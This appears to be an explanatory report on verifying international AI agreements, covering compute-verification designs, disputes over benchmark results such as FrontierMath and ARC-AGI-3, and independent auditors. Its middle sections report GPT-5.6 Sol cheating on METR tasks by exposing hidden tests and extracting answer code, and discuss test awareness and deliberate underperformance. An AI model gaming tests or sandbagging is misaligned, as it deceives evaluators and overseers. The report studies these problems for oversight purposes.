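Joint certification also lets each member cause delay. In September 2018 the United States refused to sign the certification of a new Russian aircraft with digital cameras, but signed later that month. It left the treaty in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021.

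Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier for warhead inspections in 2007, according to the UK government (2010). They wanted it to be simple, robust and fairly cheap. Britain could not show Norway a real warhead, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons, so the teams used a mock weapon containing radioactive cobalt. They also swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host and Britain the non-nuclear inspector. In December 2008 the British team visited the mock facilities in Norway to practise working under the host's restrictions. The exercises showed that a nuclear and a non-nuclear state could develop such equipment together. But the two countries are allies and the secret was imaginary, so neither had much reason to cheat.

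### Why AI chips are harder to check

Dismantling a random copy works only if engineers can understand what they find inside. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that an advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. They know of no way to map all the transistors without destroying the chip, and no way to prove that two chips are identical. A state could therefore take dozens of chips apart and still not know whether those left in the data centre had been tampered with.

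Random checks might catch a developer that rigs the chips used in a large hidden training run, because it would have to alter many of them. They may be less likely to catch an inspector trying to steal secrets, because one rigged chip in the right place might be enough.

Older and simpler chips are easier to check, because engineers can still see their parts. Harack and colleagues therefore propose leaving the AI chips unchanged and putting the verification equipment around them, for example in the network. That equipment doesn't have to be as fast as an AI chip, so the two sides could make it together in an older factory.

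### A design without jointly trusted chips

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya goes further and argues that rivals do not need a chip that they both trust. Cankaya intends the design for an agreement between states such as the United States and China, and assumes that each state may be working with all of its own companies to cheat or steal secrets.

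It relies on network taps, which are devices that copy the data passing through a cable. A customer's question to an AI model, and the answer, would go through it like this:

1. A tap on the cable into a group of servers copies everything that enters or leaves. It hashes the data in batches, without knowing whether a batch holds a question, an answer or part of a file.
2. The hashes go to the rival. The developer receives the same stream of hashes and recomputes them from its own copy of the data, to make sure that the tap sent nothing else.
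3. The developer stores the data and writes a manifest, a list of what each stretch of hashes stands for.
4. Later, the rival picks hashes at random and sends its choice down a one-way link into a sealed room in the developer's data centre. The developer has to put the matching data into the room.
5. Three sets of computers in the room check the data against the hashes, re-run the computation and test whether it broke any rule. The developer trusts one set, the rival another and a third party the last.
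6. A result leaves the room only if all three sets agree. If they find no problem, it contains nothing except the hashes that the rival picked.

The hashes commit the developer to its data, which never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. If the developer can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If a re-run gives a different answer, or the three sets of computers disagree, the two sides investigate, because the cause could be a technical fault.

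To make exact re-runs possible, the developer has to record details such as the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chip handled at once. Cankaya has demonstrated such a re-run on a model with 4 billion parameters. The heavy computation in the sealed room can run on ordinary, untrusted AI chips. A simple computer sends such a chip the question but not the developer's claimed answer, so a rigged chip can't copy the answer and has to do the calculation.

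| Part | Who supplies it | What protects the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | The rival | The developer sees everything they send and recomputes it |
| Gateway that strips hidden signals from outgoing messages | The developer | The rival's device gets a copy of what the gateway passed on |
| Fiber splitters and one-way links | Either side | Both can inspect them, or take one to a laboratory at short notice |
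| Computers in the sealed room | Developer, rival and third party, one set each | Nothing leaves unless all three agree |
| Sensors that listen for radio or sound | The rival | They can send nothing but an alarm |

A message with correct content can still carry secrets in its timing or in tiny variations of the light. To guard against this, the gateway converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and can forward messages at random intervals.

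The argument against mutually trusted chips follows from the table. The developer would have to fool the rival's own computers to clear a false declaration, and the rival would have to get a secret past the developer's own gateway to steal it. Only the splitters and links have to satisfy both sides, and a splitter is two glass fibers fused together, with no circuits in which to hide anything. Cankaya also assumes that a cheat wants to stay hidden, which means it has to beat every check, because random sampling needs to catch it only once.

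The two sides still have to trust the people and cameras that watch the equipment, because someone has to check that every cable has a tap and that nobody swaps a device. Cankaya suggests guards of different backgrounds who also watch each other, but leaves open how to install the equipment and supply it with power securely. The agreement rule also gives the rival a way to signal to people outside, since it could make its own computers disagree on purpose and they would notice that no result came out. The draft proposes limiting how many such faults each side may cause before the other can demand an investigation.

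Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent, but this is a target, not an estimate. Nobody has built the whole system. A 2026 post by the engineering firm Amodo, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, describes a pilot the firm is building with taps and re-runs on one rack of Nvidia chips. It also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to break the equipment and publishes what it finds, including failures. The post is the developers' own account and gives no results yet.

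It would also be easier to use the taps to verify that a set of machines was only serving customers than to measure how much compute a declared training run used. Chips in a training run exchange data over a second, much faster network, which is harder to tap. To monitor training, the rival would have to treat a whole cluster as one unit or record only random samples of the traffic.

### Objections to the low-trust design

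One reader objected that the rivals would still need a chip-tracking method they both trusted, since a government and its companies could secretly build a data centre. Cankaya agreed, but left the problem out of the design because it is more political than technical.

Data can also leave a building without passing through a tap, for instance as radio waves or small changes in the current on a power line. Cankaya proposes using jamming, filters and shielding to keep these hidden channels below a few thousand bits a second, rather than trying to eliminate them. At 1,000 bits a second, it would take about 250 years to smuggle out a model with a trillion parameters of 8 bits each. But a page of code with 3,000 characters would take 24 seconds, and that may be enough to reveal a new training method. The sealed room, where the rival's computers handle the developer's secrets, would therefore need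 much stricter protection. Cankaya thinks this is practical because the room might hold as few as three racks.

Training spread over several sites is a harder problem. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to do this with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. The same worry came up about a related plan to slow the connections between racks so that the racks could serve customers but not train a model together. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need about 28 hours to send one update for a model with a trillion parameters. But some newer training methods compress the updates and send them less often. One critic calculated that such a method might need only about 50 minutes of sending for every 5 minutes of computing, which would make training ten times slower but not impossible. The largest test of the method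 so far used a much smaller model and only 20 groups of chips, so nobody knows how well it would work for frontier models.

The plan's supporters gave two replies. The first was that inspectors could regularly wipe each rack's memory so that it could not build up the results of training. The first test of this took about 24 hours for one rack and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. A co-author of the plan suggested keeping the storage drives outside the racks, which might cut the time to about 43 minutes. The second reply was to limit how much data a re-run may use. A genuine answer to a customer can be reproduced from the fixed weights and a few megabytes of text, whereas one step in training a very large model depends on 10 to 20 terabytes of numbers that keep changing. This difference would make training easy to recognize even if it were spread out. But one of the method's inventors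 gave this reply, and the critic had not yet worked out whether it would succeed.

### Neutral data centres and attested chips

Harack and colleagues propose that the two sides jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. The developer would commit to its code and data, then send encrypted copies there. Programs that both sides had approved would test the copies without revealing either side's secrets to the other. Both sides would rely on the same computers, whereas in Cankaya's design each relies on its own. They would therefore have to develop the equipment jointly, or publish the design and pay outsiders to find flaws.

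If an agreement collapsed, the country hosting the neutral site might try to seize it. Harack and colleagues think focused teams could design and install the network equipment in as little as several months, but that a complete system for checking data centres would take a few years. They say the cost of the network equipment is still an open question.

Attested hardware needs less construction. Some chips contain a secret key that their owner can't read. In remote attestation, the chip hashes the code it is running and signs the hash with this key, so someone far away can check the signature and learn which code it was. Combined with encryption that hides the data from the machine's owner, this allows what the industry calls confidential computing. Two recent generations of Nvidia AI chips, Hopper and Blackwell, have these features, and Nvidia advertises that Blackwell runs almost as fast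 with them switched on.

Attestation requires everyone to trust the manufacturer and the security of the key. China might suspect that Nvidia would give an American developer the keys to forge signatures. The owner could also attack the chip in its own building, and Nvidia did not design the Hopper version to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors could send the chips a challenge every few seconds, which would leave the owner little time to tamper with them unnoticed. That would not help if the owner already had a copy of the key. Attestation may be good enough for a customer or a domestic regulator, who only needs to trust the manufacturer more than the developer, but it is much weaker between states.

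### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A developer could also prove mathematically that it had trained a model as declared, without showing the rival its weights, code or data. Most researchers had thought this would take far too much computing. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate of about 500,000 times as much as the training itself. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 preprint by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, claims that the developer's own overhead could be only 2 to 10 percent.

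The developer proves a small sample of the calculations. Before training, it commits to its data, its starting weights and a description of the procedure. During training, it also commits to the intermediate results. The auditor then randomly picks a step and some of the numbers in it. The developer repeats that step on its ordinary chips and produces a proof that those numbers follow from the committed data and procedure. If 1 percent of the numbers in a result were wrong, checking 4,605 randomly chosen numbers would almost certainly reveal the error.

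To verify a compute limit, the proofs can include a running total of operations. Each step adds to the total, and the developer can't produce a valid proof once it exceeds the declared maximum. The whole chain of proofs compresses to a file of about 200 kilobytes, which the auditor can check without learning how the model works.

The 2 to 10 percent estimate is for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which the authors assume cost $100 million to train. Most of it comes from making the chips give exactly repeatable results. That part was 1.6 to 8.2 percent in tests on eight chips with a 7-billion-parameter model, but Llama 3.1 405B has nearly 60 times as many parameters and was trained on 16,384 chips. Single calculations in large models are also often split among the chips in a server, and making that repeatable with present software reduces the connection speed by 64 to 89 percent. The authors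 propose new software to avoid this loss but have not written it.

The estimate also leaves out the cost of producing the proofs. By the authors' figures, a complete proof of one training step would take 1,024 chips about seven hours, so an auditor would mostly ask for proofs of small pieces of a step. On that basis, the authors expect the proofs to add less than 1 percent to the cost of the run.

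Nobody has tested the system as a whole. The authors say nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof, in the kind of arithmetic AI chips actually use, for the half of a full training step that calculates how to adjust the weights. They call this the riskiest part of their plan, because a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign it. The closest results are for smaller tasks. One earlier system took about 13 minutes on a single chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens, and another proved one step of a light form of extra training.

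Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype could be ready in about 36 months. It would not cover reinforcement learning, training at several sites, or models such as DeepSeek-V3 that use only part of their weights for each token.

Proofs about models that are serving customers are closer to practical use, again because of sampling. Cankaya calculates that a company with 200,000 chips could set aside 100 of them to produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof passed, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.03 percent of that day's requests broke the rules. But the software that produces the proofs can also contain mistakes, and such mistakes have let people prove false statements undetected.

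| Route | What both sides must still trust | Cost | How far along it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps, with re-runs on each side's own computers | Guards, installation and simple optical parts | Target below 10 percent of the hardware, ideally 1 percent | Draft design, with pilots on a few racks |
| Jointly built equipment and a neutral data centre | The shared computers and whoever guards the site | Unclear | Plan that needs a few years of work |
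| Attested chips | The manufacturer and its keys | Little loss of speed, according to Nvidia | On sale, but not safe against a state that owns the chips |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | The proof software and the network taps | Estimated at 2 to 10 percent, plus the proofs | Parts tested on small models |

The last row includes taps because the proofs also depend on them. Without an independent record from the network, a developer could commit to a consistent set of numbers for a training run that never took place on its machines.

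### Does a good proof make the auditor irrelevant?

The choice of auditor hardly matters for the calculation that a proof covers. Anyone can check the proof with the same public program, so an auditor's bias for or against the developer can't change the result. The auditor also no longer has to see the weights or the code, so the developer has less reason to refuse one sent by a rival.

Somebody still has to decide what the developer must prove. A valid proof that pre-training stayed under the limit would leave out reinforcement learning, which could push the total over it. The rival might not notice the omission, because it sees only a hash of the training procedure. Other claims are even harder to define. One participant in the discussions expected companies to stretch the meaning of "inference", the ordinary use of a finished model, to include training.

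A rival also needs to know that every cable has a tap. If a data centre has 1,000 cables and an installer friendly to the developer leaves one without a tap, the proofs about the other 999 will still be valid and won't reveal the gap. A rival that re-inspected 300 cables at random would have a 30 percent chance of finding it. It would do better to send its own engineers to the installation, with the developer's engineers watching them.

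A proof about declared machines cannot show that no undeclared machines exist. The rival's own staff would still have to search for hidden data centres and unregistered chips, but it would be easier to let them in if the proofs meant they did not need to see the secrets of the declared runs.

The auditor's loyalties matter again when a check fails. Chips occasionally make errors that nobody notices at the time, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 of them in a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's. An auditor can't tell from a single error whether it was an accident or tampering, and a cheat could try to disguise tampering as accidents. As with a scratched chip casing, the two sides' auditors would probably disagree. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice, but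 leaves open who would make that finding.

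## Verifying evaluation results

Two auditors measuring a training run's compute can look at the same chips and power meters, but a test score comes from running the test and depends on how it is run. "The model scored 40 percent on test Y" means that one version of the model answered one set of questions under certain conditions, and that somebody marked the answers by certain rules. People usually also infer from the score what the model can or can't do.

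A developer may want a high score on a mathematics test that it plans to advertise, and a low score on a test of how much its model helps people build biological weapons. A rival's auditor usually wants the opposite.

| Part of the claim | What the developer could distort | What a rival's auditor could distort | Available check |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model | Submit a different version from the one the public uses | Test an old version and present it as current | Hashes of the weights and the software around them |
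| This test | Train on the questions, or pay for a test that suits it | Write faulty questions that nobody else can see | Questions that the developer has not seen and a third party has reviewed |
| These conditions | Report the best of many runs, or barely try | Give the model too little time or memory, or coach it | Settings and number of runs fixed beforehand |
| This scoring | Pick the rule for doubtful answers that suits it | Pick the opposite rule | Written rules, and a second marker who reads the transcripts |
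| This inference | Present a low score as proof that the ability is missing | Present success at a puzzle as proof of danger | A narrow claim, tested by more than one method |

### The model and the software around it

If the developer committed to the weights, an evaluator can confirm that she has the right ones. But people use a model as part of a larger system, with instructions, filters and tools. RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) points out that one model can underpin many systems with different risks, so the commitment has to cover the surrounding software and settings too.

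Developers have announced scores for models that differed from the ones they released. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had published Llama 4 results from an internal version. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, found that the released version of OpenAI's o3 did much worse than the preview it had tested in December 2024 (The Decoder, *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*). The preview's score may have been accurate, but it did not reflect the performance of the model customers received.

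To test a model for dangerous abilities, an evaluator needs a version without safeguards, because the public version may refuse to help with a weapon, and a refusal gets the same score as not knowing how. The evaluator also needs the public version to test whether the safeguards hold.

### FrontierMath and who owns the test

In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that it kept unpublished so developers could not train on them. On December 20 OpenAI said o3 had solved more than 25 percent of the problems. According to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025), most rival models had solved about 2 percent.

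A new version of Epoch's paper on the test came out the same day and thanked OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI, as the forum discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* pointed out in January 2025. Epoch then set out the arrangement in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

- OpenAI had commissioned and paid for 300 problems, and owned them.
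- It had the problems and the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing. For those it would get the problems only.
- Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.
- Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission before it could reveal OpenAI's involvement.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied in the discussion that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Others answered that a developer can gain from a test without training on it, by running it on many experimental versions of a model and keeping the changes that raise the score. OpenAI said it had not used the problems to guide the development of o3, but outsiders had no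 way to check.

The 50 held-back problems were supposed to provide that check, but they were not ready when OpenAI announced its score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said in January that he personally believed the score but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. Even a finished set of 50 would give only a rough measure. If a model can solve a quarter of such problems on average, chance alone could move its score on the set by about 12 percentage points either way. A developer that has the problems without the solutions can also hire mathematicians to solve them.

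In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10 percent. The gap between this and OpenAI's earlier 25 percent does not show that OpenAI lied. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had said in December that the 25 percent came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model had a lot of computing time to think. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI also published a lower figure in December, which matched Epoch's. OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of the model, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems, so nobody can say how much of the gap came from the model, the problems or the computing time.

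OpenAI did not choose who tested o3 in April, and Epoch reported a figure that embarrassed OpenAI, its funder. Epoch ran the test independently, but OpenAI still had the advantage of having seen it, which no other developer had. An agreement on who appoints the evaluator should therefore also cover who pays for the test, who owns it and who can see it.

Secrecy also leaves fewer people to notice mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more, together 42 percent of the test. A model loses the point if it correctly answers a problem whose answer key is wrong. If honest mathematicians can make that many mistakes, a hostile auditor could plant a few and claim they were accidents.

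### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3, the latest ARC Prize test, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. A program called a harness connects the model to the game. It passes on the model's moves and determines how much the model can remember.

OpenAI objected to the official ARC-AGI-3 harness in July 2026, after its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize long records, as it does in its own products. Sol's score on the public games went from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

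ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways in September. The table gives some results from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, for different settings of how much the model reasons before it moves.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

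The two figures people quote, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, are the best results from each column. The harness made far more difference than the reasoning effort. With OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort, Astra beat its best score in the standard harness by 34 points.

ARC Prize says the standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the other measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Auditors could honestly disagree about which to use. A competitor's auditor could prefer the standard harness because it tests every model the same way, and OpenAI's could prefer the other because customers get those features. For judging whether a model is dangerous, the higher score matters more, because someone who wants to misuse the model will also choose the better harness.

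The better harness is harder to audit, though. In the standard harness, the model carries forward notes that anyone can read. With OpenAI's features, it also carries forward reasoning that ARC Prize can't see. An auditor who suspected OpenAI of secretly giving the model hints would have less to examine.

Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage did this. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that its harness got 99.95 percent from Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model with an official score of 30.16. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it is right, the official scores greatly exaggerate Astra's lead over Opus 5.

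OpenAI has complained that a poor harness hides its model's ability on ARC-AGI-3's puzzles. Its opponents can reply that it can hardly rely on a poor harness when its model is tested for weapons-related abilities. A rival's auditor could ask for a rule that tests for dangerous abilities must use settings at least as good as those behind the developer's advertised scores.

### Picking the best run

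A published score can easily change even when the test stays the same, as the announcement of GPT-6 Astra shows. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's web page from launch day and found that Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and later back to 4.2. A mathematics score for Anthropic's competing model went from 87.8 percent to 78 and then to 83. OpenAI said that most scores vary by a few points depending on the exact version, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Some of the changes favored its competitors.

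According to a note on the page, scores were "the maximum at any effort". Reporting a maximum raises the score even if every run is conducted honestly. Suppose a model's results vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of six runs will then be about 2.5 points above the model's average, which can be enough to pass a competitor. The remedy is to report every run, or to say beforehand which one will count.

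Outsiders could not tell which of OpenAI's changes were corrections. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the technical document for Astra did not even give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI data company Snorkel AI was not surprised by late changes, but he wants developers to say what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

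METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how well a model does software work by its time horizon. It gives the model tasks that take skilled people different amounts of time, then works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it hid code in its practice submissions to reveal the secret tests that would mark its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon then depended on what to do with these attempts:

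- If they count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, the horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40.
- If METR leaves them out, it is about 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.
- If they count as successes, it is over 270 hours.

Suppose, for example, that a model solves 4 of 10 long tasks without cheating, fails 3 and cheats on 3. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 57 percent if the tester excludes those tasks, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. A time horizon is even more sensitive to this choice, because it depends on where the success rate crosses 50 percent. Excluding Sol's cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

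Each rule can be defended. A model that cheats has not done the work, so a customer would count it as a failure. But the model might have been able to do the work honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Someone worried about models breaking through computer security may count the cheating as a success, though finding a bug in a test takes a different skill from finishing a project that takes people 270 hours.

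METR regards none of the three figures as robust. It still concluded from the long-term trend, and from other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. That judgment is reasonable, but it means the outside evaluator relied partly on the developer's figures after its own measurement failed.

### How two honest auditors can disagree

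Suppose an agreement requires extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. The developer's auditor applies METR's usual rule to Sol and reports 11.3 hours, which is below the limit. The rival's auditor says the limit is meant to catch models that can reach a difficult goal by any means, so they count the cheating as success and report over 270 hours. The two auditors could agree about what happened in every transcript and still disagree about what the agreement means, as in the dispute over whether reinforcement learning counts toward training compute.

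The auditors could also disagree about how to run the evaluation, before they score anything. METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so an auditor who reminds the model three times not to exploit bugs may see less cheating than one who mentions it once. Auditors may also use different harnesses, stop after different numbers of attempts, or disagree about whether a hint in the prompt was fair, and each would describe all these choices as ordinary professional judgment.

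### Agreeing on the protocol first

The simplest protection is to make these choices before anyone knows which result they will produce. The developer publishes a hash of the model and its software, so that it can't swap the model later. The auditor publishes a hash of the questions, the harness, the number of runs and the scoring rules, so that she can't replace questions that turn out too easy or drop runs she dislikes.

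If the parties commit to a harness too early, they may be stuck with one that works badly. They can avoid that by practicing on a separate set of questions and committing just before the real test. Epoch comes close to this with FrontierMath. It keeps most problems private but publishes 12 of them, along with the prompt and the token limits. A model may use up to a million tokens and has to answer after 660,000. Another tester who gets a higher score can check whether she allowed the model more tokens.

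Scoring rules also need examples of what counts as cheating, because METR had a rule for Sol and still had to decide which attempts the rule covered. Two markers could read the doubtful transcripts separately, without knowing how their decisions would affect the total score. The auditor should report the score under each plausible rule, and the agreement should specify which of those scores triggers a penalty.

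A government network with ten members, including the United States and the European Union, is trying to agree on how to test advanced models, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). China is not a member, so an agreement between the two leading AI powers could not simply adopt the network's rules.

### Two teams look for the same ability

A protocol fixed in advance suits a test with set questions. Finding the limit of what a model can do is more like research, because testers change their approach after each failure. For that kind of testing, each side can bring its own team, and the two teams can work separately.

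If the developer's team gets 20 percent and the rival's gets 60, the higher score should stand as long as the rival's team can repeat it. Averaging the two scores would not be useful, because the model has done what the developer's team could not get it to do. Using the higher score gives the rival's team a strong reason to work hard and leaves the developer's team little to gain from holding back.

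The developer needs protection against coaching. A hostile evaluation team could put half the solution in the prompt or train the model on the answers, and then measure its own knowledge rather than the model's. To prevent this, the team should give its finished prompts and tools to a third party to run on similar questions the team has never seen. The developer can read the transcripts and object to specific hints.

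Results from several teams can also be combined question by question. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, written when OpenAI's GPT-5 was new, pooled well over a hundred runs by different models and testers and counted a problem as within reach if any run had solved it. It estimated that the total would probably stay below 70 percent even with many more attempts. The solved problems are solid evidence of what models could do, but the ceiling is much weaker evidence because some of the unsolved problems may have contained errors that Epoch later corrected.

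All of this takes time, which evaluators rarely get. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, had four business days with Astra before its release. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Adding a second team does not help much if neither team has time to get past its first ideas.

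### Sealed tests

Normally, either the developer has to give the evaluator its model's weights or the evaluator has to show the developer her questions, and neither wants to. When an evaluator sends questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer could record them and train its next model on the answers.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test inside a trusted execution environment, sealed off from the machine's owner. Their procedure works like this:

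1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. The sealed environment starts up and proves to both sides which software it is running.
3. The developer sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test.
4. It runs the test and publishes a signed record that links the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions to a single result.
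5. When the public later uses the model inside another sealed environment, that environment checks that the weights have the same hash. Each answer comes with a signature that a user can check against the published record.

The procedure deals well with the first part of an evaluation claim, since a developer can't earn the score with one model and release another. The prototype ran on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 and took about 110 times as long as running the same model on an AI chip without the seal, which cost $0.12. The model had to be compressed to fit, and it scored 51.4 percent on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9 percent for the full version. Schnabl and colleagues expect AI chips with built-in sealing to bring the extra cost down to about five times.

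Two pilots have used such chips. In 2024 Anthropic and the British institute tried the method, using GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology data set in place of their secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took just over one minute. The participants spent the rest of the time writing, reading and approving the test program.

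In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, an American research institute on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with unpublished questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions. However, Google owned the cloud that hosted the test, so the evaluators relied on the chips' protections against the company they were testing, which a rival state would probably not accept.

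Sealing makes some other disputes harder to settle. METR found Sol's cheating by examining what the model had done. The Attestable Audits procedure publishes only a total score, so if Sol took a sealed test like that, outsiders couldn't see how it got that result. The developer also can't challenge a faulty question that it never sees. Solving both problems requires a neutral person to read the questions and transcripts after the test and report any faults. The two sides have to agree on who that person is.

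A sealed test also suits fixed questions better than elicitation. A team that changes its method after every failed attempt would need the developer to approve new code each time, unless the developer approved a flexible program at the start. But a more flexible program would make it easier for a hostile team to extract the developer's secrets.

### What a low score leaves open

A model that succeeds at a dangerous task once in 200 attempts on average has a 37 percent chance of failing 200 times in a row. A user who can try 1,000 times has a more than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. More test attempts narrow the range of plausible success rates, but only for the prompts and tools that the testers used. ARC Prize could have run GPT-6 Astra in the standard harness any number of times without learning that the same model could score 99.9 percent with a different setup.

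A developer can support a claim that a competent team with a stated budget failed to get the model to do something, but not a claim that the model can't do it. Anyone relying on the result can ask how good the team was, how long it had and whether it tried training the model further. They can also try the team's methods on a model known to have the ability.

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching. If a model deliberately holds back, its score will be misleading even when the questions are hidden and the machines are sealed. Evaluators can make a test look more like ordinary use, but it is hard to tell whether the model still recognizes it as a test.

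One sign that a model has noticed a test is that it mentions the test in its reasoning. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another evaluator, found GPT-5.6 Sol did this far less than its predecessor. METR still observed substantial test awareness in the same model. The two findings are compatible, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it. But the developer's auditor and the rival's could each cite an honest evaluator for the conclusion they prefer.

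An honest developer also has difficulty answering an accusation of deliberate failure, since a rival can make one about any low score. The two sides could agree beforehand on what evidence would support the accusation, such as a much higher score after a little extra training, or a drop that appears only when the questions look like a test. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks for the sake of long-term goals. That evidence would have to be gathered again for each new model.

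METR found Sol's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might be better at hiding it. METR says ordinary pre-release tests can't show whether such a model behaves better or only hides its misbehavior better, because the evidence is in the developer's internal systems.

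## How frontier developers choose and admit outside auditors

If the best evidence about a model's behavior is in the developer's internal systems, an evaluator needs access to those systems. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised independent evaluators access close to an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same. By December both companies had signed agreements with outsiders, but on very different terms.

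In every case the developer picked the evaluator. The agreements differ in who pays, what the evaluator may see and what she may publish.

### Accenture's evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator six days after Amodei's promise. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Embedded evaluators are supposed to watch models in training, follow release decisions, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

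Anthropic pays Faculty directly for its work. It gave the work's urgency as the reason, and said that in the long term funding should come from pooled or government sources, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. A pool would end Faculty's dependence on Anthropic's fees, but Anthropic could still choose a different evaluator next time.

Accenture has business ties to Anthropic beyond the fee. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture to sell companies services built around Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. For Accenture, F (the business an auditor loses by reporting a violation) therefore includes whatever it earns from helping customers use Claude, since a damaging report would make Claude harder for its consultants to sell. Anthropic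 also needs Accenture, so it might find Accenture harder to dismiss than a small evaluator. But this mutual dependence gives both companies a reason to avoid a public quarrel.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published an open letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". AFP reports that the letter set these minimum conditions for an evaluating organization:

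- No frontier AI company owns or governs it.
- It has no other significant commercial business with those companies.
- It accepts no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

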